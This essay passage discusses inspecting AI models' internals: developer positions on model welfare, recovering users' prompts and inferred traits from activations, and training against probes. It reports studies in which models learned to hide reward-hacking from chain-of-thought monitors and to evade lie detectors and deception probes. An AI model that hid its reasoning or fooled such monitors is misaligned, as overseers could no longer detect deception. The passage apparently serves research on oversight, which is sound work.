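Developers have taken different positions on model welfare. Anthropic began a research programme on it in 2025 and let some Claude models end abusive conversations. In its constitution for Claude, the company says that it is uncertain about the model's moral status and that research on Claude raises serious ethical questions, but it also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that there was no evidence of consciousness in AI systems and that work on their welfare was premature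 and dangerous. No leading developer appears to have offered its models a right to keep their internal workings from being inspected.

It seems right to inspect the mind of a delegate with real power. An unsuspected bad motive could fairly clearly harm people, while any harm a probe does to the model is speculative. Uncertainty about that harm is a better reason to avoid needlessly rerunning unpleasant scenarios than to leave a delegate's motives unexamined.

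### Users' secrets in the activations

Users have a much clearer claim to privacy than models do. A model's activations are computed from what users type, and an inspector can often reconstruct that text from them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) argues that different prompts almost always produce different activations, and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt. A company that deleted a conversation but kept the activations might therefore still be able to recover it.

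Activations can also reveal things that the user never wrote. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a chatbot's internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class. If an AI delegate handled complaints for a ministry's personnel office, its activations might represent an employee as pregnant or depressed even if she had mentioned neither. An inspector looking for the delegate's motives could come across this by accident.

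A description of a user might also be false, because natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details. An invented illness in a personnel file could do serious harm. Inspectors should be at least as careful with descriptions of users as with descriptions of the model's aims.

A principal can reduce these risks without giving up inspection. She can run a probe as the model works and store only its score, or test the model on invented cases. To be able to investigate real incidents, she can keep encrypted transcripts and regenerate the activations from them later. But any rule that makes her delete users' data quickly will also limit how far back she can investigate.

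### Penalising what an inspector reads

There is also a practical reason to give AI systems something like Shaheed's second protection, freedom from punishment for their thoughts, even if they have no right to it. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever a probe detects that the model is planning to deceive someone. Training will adjust the weights until the probe's score falls, which can happen either because the model stops planning to deceive or because it represents the same plan in a way the probe can't read.

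Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and described the cheating in its written reasoning, or chain of thought. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

Results with probes have been mixed. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) trained models with deceptive answers rated higher unless a lie detector flagged them. With one training method, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. But the same method produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies or the training kept the model close to its original state. In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness and colleagues (2025) taught models to disguise harmless concepts when told that a probe was monitoring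 for them. The models could then also evade probes for deception, which had not been used in training.

A developer can still act on what it finds, but rejecting a model is safer than training it to pass inspection. Suppose it has 100 candidate models, 20 of which have a bad motive, and a probe that catches 16 of the 20 with no false alarms. If it discards those 16, 84 models remain, and four of them (about 5%) are bad. If it instead trains the 16 against the probe, and half acquire better aims while half learn to hide their bad motive, all 100 models will pass and 12 of them will be bad.
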